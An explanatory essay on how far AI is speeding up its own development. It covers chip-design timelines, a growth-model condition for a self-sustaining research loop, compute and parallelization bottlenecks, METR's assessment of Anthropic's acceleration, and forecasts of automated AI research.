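About 24 of the 40 months between the first hiring and volume production in late 2027 come after tape-out. If the detailed design would have taken 18 months without AI instead of 9, the whole project would have taken 49 months, so AI would have sped it up by a factor of only about 1.2. Even if AI had finished the detailed design in a day, the project would still have taken about 31 months.

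Much of the remaining time goes to making and testing the chip. An advanced chip goes through many hundreds of manufacturing steps, and a wafer (the disc of silicon that holds many chips) typically spends three months or more in the factory. Engineers then package the chip with its memory, test it, fix any problems and often send a revised version through the same process. In August 2026, nine months after Jalapeño's tape-out, the factory was making a second version that should do about 25% more work per watt. Only a "limited number" of Jalapeño systems will be in place this year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

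Software for the same chip improved much faster. Shan and colleagues saw the chip's output more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts, though OpenAI notes that this does not apply to the whole model. The chip's designers meant it to be easy for AI to program, so better models should be able to get more out of installed chips. That could partly make up for slow hardware progress, until the software approaches the hardware's limits.

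Faster design also doesn't create more factories. If the existing ones are at capacity, a new AI chip has to displace another chip from production, and AI developers gain only the difference between the two. Anthropic lists the pace of chip fabrication and the growth of power grids among the things that could limit AI progress more than intelligence does.

### A limit that a company chose

Developers can also choose not to use this route fully. Thompson (2024), in *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a running list of AI milestones, quotes Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic said it had "deliberately limited" during training the skills that most directly speed up AI development, namely writing kernels for AI chips and improving the design of language models. It held both at about the level of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

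This makes the abilities of public models a less reliable guide to how far AI could speed up its own development, because a limit on one model doesn't show what a company's unreleased models can do or how it uses them. The limit also does little to slow the field as long as competitors strengthen the abilities it restricts, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.6 specifically to write kernels well.

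## When the feedback loop sustains itself

AI developers already have a short, fast loop in which models improve the software and chips they run on. Whether such a loop can keep accelerating by itself depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more research, but each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. Economists have a simple growth model for working out which effect is stronger.

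### The condition

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure A by efficiency: if A doubles, developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. In the model, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponents mean the same as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation for technology as a whole. λ describes how strongly progress responds to effort, and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed research effort improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

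Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the mechanism: better software enlarges the workforce of AI researchers, and the larger workforce produces still better software. If software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

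A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

When λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research, roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop is therefore self-sustaining if r is above 1.

With β = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before. This factor is 0.87 at λ = 1.2 and 1.15 at λ = 0.8. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

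| λ (equal to r when β = 1) | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 21 months | 42 months | 20 years |

In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into less than eight years. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall below 1, for example as software approaches the best that its hardware allows. The loop in the last row fades instead of sustaining itself, but software still becomes a thousand times better in 20 years.

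The model also shows why I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is not inevitable. Even if AI does all the research, progress slows when the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to search for them.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from historical growth rates. If software improves at a steady percentage rate, growing effort must be exactly offsetting the growing difficulty, so

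λ × (growth of effort) = β × (growth of software)

and r is the growth of software divided by the growth of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1, exactly on the borderline.

That result depends heavily on which measure of software progress they choose. They list several published estimates, and the table shows the r that each implies if effort triples every year. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

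| Estimate of software progress per year | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 |

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought used a similarly wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

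Estimating r is hard partly because nobody observes software progress directly. Researchers calculate how much models should have improved from extra computing power alone and attribute the rest to software, so any error about computing power causes an error about software. Research effort is also hard to measure. The number of staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, but not all of them are researchers, and the companies do not publish how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing tenfold a year while software still improves only threefold, r is about 0.5.

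All these figures also come from a period when people did most of the research. AI researchers might duplicate one another's work more than people do, or less, and either would change λ.

### When AI does only part of the research

The condition r > 1 assumes that research effort rises in step with software quality, which may not be true while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the loop into steps that researchers could measure today. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

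On past trends, doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, so each point must raise effort by about 15% or more. The observed increase seems to be smaller. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9% per point. Doubling software quality would then raise research effort only about 1.5-fold, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold.

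Cunningham and colleagues think that even 9% is too high, because staff probably overestimate their gains and because people's work is only part of research effort. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the value of an extra point has probably risen over that time, since a model that can run whole experiments helps much more than one that completes lines of code.

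### AI researchers need chips for experiments

The best-known objection to a software loop is that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software creates more AI researchers without creating more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

To see how much this matters, suppose that

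E = L^a × K^(1−a)

where L is the number of researchers, human or AI, K is the computing power for experiments, and a is the relative importance of researchers. If K stays fixed while L grows in proportion to A, effort grows only as A^a, and the condition for a self-sustaining loop becomes a × r > 1. If researchers and experiments matter equally, r has to exceed 2.

Spending gives a hint about the real value of a. A company that spends efficiently divides its money between inputs according to how much each contributes. Researchers' salaries have been about a third of the cost of training leading models, so a would be about one third. In that case r would have to exceed 3, which is higher than any value in the table above.

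The formula may still overstate how easily the loop can sustain itself, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. In reality, more thinking may stop helping beyond some point, as in Amdahl's law. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to try to measure how well each can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive.

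One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers can train a test model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many tests. The usefulness of K then also grows in proportion to A, and the condition returns to r > 1. This works only if results from small models reliably predict results for large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the methods developed so far have helped large models much more than small ones, which suggests that many improvements need more computing power before they help much. But that may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Developers expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that work best on a fixed number. They would have a strong reason to search for them if the supply of chips stopped growing.

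AI might also choose better experiments. In a comparison by Anthropic, models released in 2025 made better research decisions than people 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Avoiding bad experiments saves the resource that is scarce. This reply seems stronger than the first, but it has a limit, because even a researcher with perfect judgment has to run some experiments.

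The supply of chips is also growing about 3.3-fold a year. That would keep software progress going, but as long as people pay for and build the chips, the growth is an outside input and the loop does not sustain itself.

### Research that has to happen in order

Even unlimited chips would not let a million AI researchers work a million times faster than one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard growth models have no upper limit on speed, since in these models enough researchers can always finish the work in any given time. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI and a co-author of Cunningham's paper, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and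 then build on the results.

AI research has the same problem in two forms. Some experiments have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips only let more experiments run at once. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and avoid duplication. This may be harder for copies of one model than for a varied group of people, because the copies are likely to share blind spots. But the copies also have an advantage in that they can start from identical knowledge and exchange complete records of their work.

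Trammell calls the tools for dividing up research "parallelization technology" and distinguishes three cases. If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition on r still applies. If they improve more slowly than effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If they improve only just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate only once.

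Nobody knows which case applies to AI. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The limit would be the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit moves.

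### Loops that pass through several fields

A software feedback loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself might still do so with help from other fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. An invented example with two fields illustrates this. Each entry is the rise in discoveries per year that follows from a 1% improvement.

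| | Software improves by 1% | Chips improve by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Software discoveries | +0.5% | +0.6% |
| Chip discoveries | +0.6% | +0.5% |

Growth accelerates only if a 1% improvement raises discoveries by more than 1%. Improving software alone or chips alone can't do this. But if both improve by 1%, discoveries in each field rise by 1.1%, so the two fields accelerate together.

The network's overall strength is a property of the whole table, known in mathematics as its dominant eigenvalue. When both fields have the same effect on themselves, it equals

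own effect + √(first link × second link)

In the example, the strength is 0.5 + √(0.6 × 0.6) = 1.1. If better software added only 0.1% to chip discoveries, the strength would fall to 0.5 + √(0.6 × 0.1) = 0.74, and growth would slow. If that link were zero, the link in the other direction would make no difference to the loop.

Davidson and colleagues also account for money, since better AI raises economic output, which pays for more research and chips. In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI, growth becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated and other fields are only 5% automated. Cunningham and colleagues later found that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. The two results are compatible because the simulation starts from full automation of software research, while the later estimate describes today's partial automation.

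Funding can also stop. Investors have financed much of the growth of AI companies, so the economic loop depends partly on their expectations. Political resistance is another obstacle. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Forethought distinguishes three loops within AI itself.

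| Loop | What AI improves | Length of one round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | Days to months |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and the machines that make them | Typically several years |
| Chip production | The number of chips, through more factories, materials and power | Several years or more |

The software loop is the fastest, but it is limited to existing chips. The other two loops ease that limit, but each round takes much longer. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, for instance, takes about 40 months from the first hiring to volume production. Quantum computers would mainly affect the chip-technology loop, by helping to find new materials. Fusion plants and asteroid mines would support chip production and the power supply.

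Progress in AI research may not spread equally to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code against a test, from the broad ones most of the economy needs. A software loop needs only the narrow abilities. AI could rapidly get better at improving AI while its help to fusion engineers grew at an ordinary pace, because engineers have few quick tests to train it on.

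Even the software loop might run only in spurts. If AI can improve only some of the algorithms used in training, the others soon use almost all the remaining compute, and by Amdahl's law progress stalls.

### How strong is a loop through fusion?

A loop through another field has several links, and its strength is the product of their strengths. In the fusion example below, every number is invented except electricity's share of the cost of computing, which is about 8%.

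| Step | Share passed on | What remains of a 10% improvement in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI makes fusion research more productive | 0.3 | 3% |
| More productive research makes electricity cheaper | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Cheaper electricity pays for more computing | 0.08 | 0.12% |
| More computing makes AI better | 0.5 | 0.06% |

The strength of this loop is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.006, far below 1. Doubling every link would multiply the strength by 16, but that would only raise it to about 0.1. If data centres were short of power rather than money, the third link might be close to 1, because 1% more electricity would allow 1% more computing. With that link at 1, the loop's strength would be 0.075.

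Such a weak loop could still matter by adding to a stronger one. If the software loop had a strength of 0.95, another 0.075 would take the total above 1. But the contribution would be useful only if it arrived in time, and delay is a serious weakness of any loop that involves building power stations. The gain from a loop with a strength of 1.2 doubles after about four rounds, which takes a year if each round lasts three months and 60 years if each lasts 15 years. At the recent pace, AI hardware would become about 150 times more energy-efficient in 15 years without any help from fusion.

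### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, most evidence on the strength of the software loop came from individual tasks and staff surveys. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the progress of a whole company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took METR eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

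METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

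The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first would be a reason to trust the lower figure, and the second would mean comparisons with other companies are misleading.

METR guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, progress without it would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. The same calculation with the 1.4 figure gives 1.3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain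 the acceleration. METR does think that factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

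In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. From that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

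AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower because it concerns well-specified tasks with easily scored answers, but it is still the most direct measurement so far of a field speed-up within AI, rather than a task speed-up.

### Faster progress is not yet a self-sustaining loop

A fairly strong loop could double the pace of progress and still be too weak to sustain itself. Suppose growing numbers of staff and chips alone would improve software by 100 units a year, and each unit of improvement leads to another half unit, a loop strength of 0.5. Yearly progress then rises towards 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 units and levels off at twice its original pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength at 0.56, which would eventually make software progress about 2.3 times as fast. This is close to METR's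 figure, but the two are not directly comparable because METR's includes progress from additional computing power.

Researchers would have to show that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs to identify a self-sustaining loop. Nobody has been able to observe this because no company has stopped hiring or buying chips. Some of the recent growth in inputs also can't be repeated. For example, the share of research computing used by OpenAI's coding agents can't grow another 100-fold if it is already above 1%.

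Benchmark scores can jump for other reasons. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers three that might explain why Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend. The model might be a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period, or it might have made an unusually large increase in training computing power that it could not repeat. METR's later work makes the last explanation much less likely. The catch-up explanation is harder to dismiss, because it would also help explain why the figure for all developers is only 1.4.

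Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump in progress with Mythos and the old rate otherwise, but argues that the newer internal models rule this out because they also lie above the old trend. This is good evidence against a single jump, but weaker evidence that progress is still accelerating. Establishing that would take more models over a longer period.

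### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic removed, draws a much more dramatic conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers far more than twofold. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through both better software and more training computing power. If the growth of computing power stays the same, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. For example, if each provided half of the earlier progress, software progress would have to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
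2. Software progress depends on both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments has not accelerated, the speed-up of researchers has to be the square of the speed-up of software, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace takes more and more work, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold.

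Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. Other estimates are lower. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started with Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' total output, though some METR colleagues dispute the assumptions behind this.

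If researchers are already working ten times faster, and the better models they produce speed them up further, the acceleration could compound. Cotra finds that a "naive extrapolation" would lead to superintelligence within a year. But the same three steps can also be read as evidence that progress is hard to accelerate. On Cotra's figures, making researchers ten times faster has only doubled the pace of progress, and the third step means that even this pace will slow unless the speed-up keeps growing.

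If researchers and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's second step, making researchers 12 times faster multiplies total research effort by √12, or about 3.5. Anthropic's internal models should be at least 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this comes to at most about 8% more effort per point, roughly half the 15% threshold for a self-sustaining loop. The calculation rests on informal self-reports and an uncertain r, and if r were 2, the loop would already be at the threshold. The 8% is also an average since early 2025. If the latest points have raised effort much more than the earlier ones, the loop could be closer to the threshold than this average suggests.

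METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks. This is unfortunate, because Cotra and more sceptical readers disagree mainly about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold AI researchers back.

### Forecasts

Forecasters have tended to underestimate the recent pace. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress on another METR measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reason given was that companies can't keep rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning indefinitely. METR's assessment of Anthropic found no strong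 diminishing returns as of October, though the prediction extends through 2027.

In August 2025 METR asked experts and forecasters with strong records about a larger change, a tripling by 2029 of the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines software progress with the amount of computing. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median forecaster 8%. The question is still open because a doubling at one company falls short of a tripling, but both groups would probably give higher estimates today.

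People closer to the companies expect more. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Todd from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. Both are forecasts of automation, and progress would still slow afterwards if r is below 1.
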